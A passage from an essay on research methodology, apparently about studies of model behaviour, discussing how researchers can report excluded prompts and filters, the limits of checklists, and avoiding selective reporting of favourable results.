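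Exploratory researchers might object that they don't yet know which inputs matter, and that strict rules would discourage them from trying things. Lan and colleagues accept that their field has benefited from informality, and propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. Lin and Liu would apply their rules only to papers that make causal claims. A similar compromise would work for excluded inputs. Someone exploring a new behaviour could use whichever prompts seem interesting, as long as they said so. They would need results on the other prompts only before making a general claim about the model.

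Some selection also can't be summarised by a simple count. Karvonen and colleagues developed their screening instructions by repeatedly reading the behaviours that CHIVE had flagged and revising the instructions when the results were uninteresting or too similar. They described this process, but a list of every prompt they lost interest in would be of little use.

The most serious objection is that researchers may fill in a form without learning anything from it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A form for exclusions is partly protected against this because its numbers must add up and other people can rerun the analysis if the researchers release the excluded inputs.

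Researchers who try many filters and report only the most favourable one can mislead readers even if they describe that filter accurately. Choosing the main population of inputs before seeing the results would help, as would listing the other filters they tried. Where choosing in advance is impractical, the result on all measurable inputs is a useful default because it leaves researchers fewer choices after they see the data.
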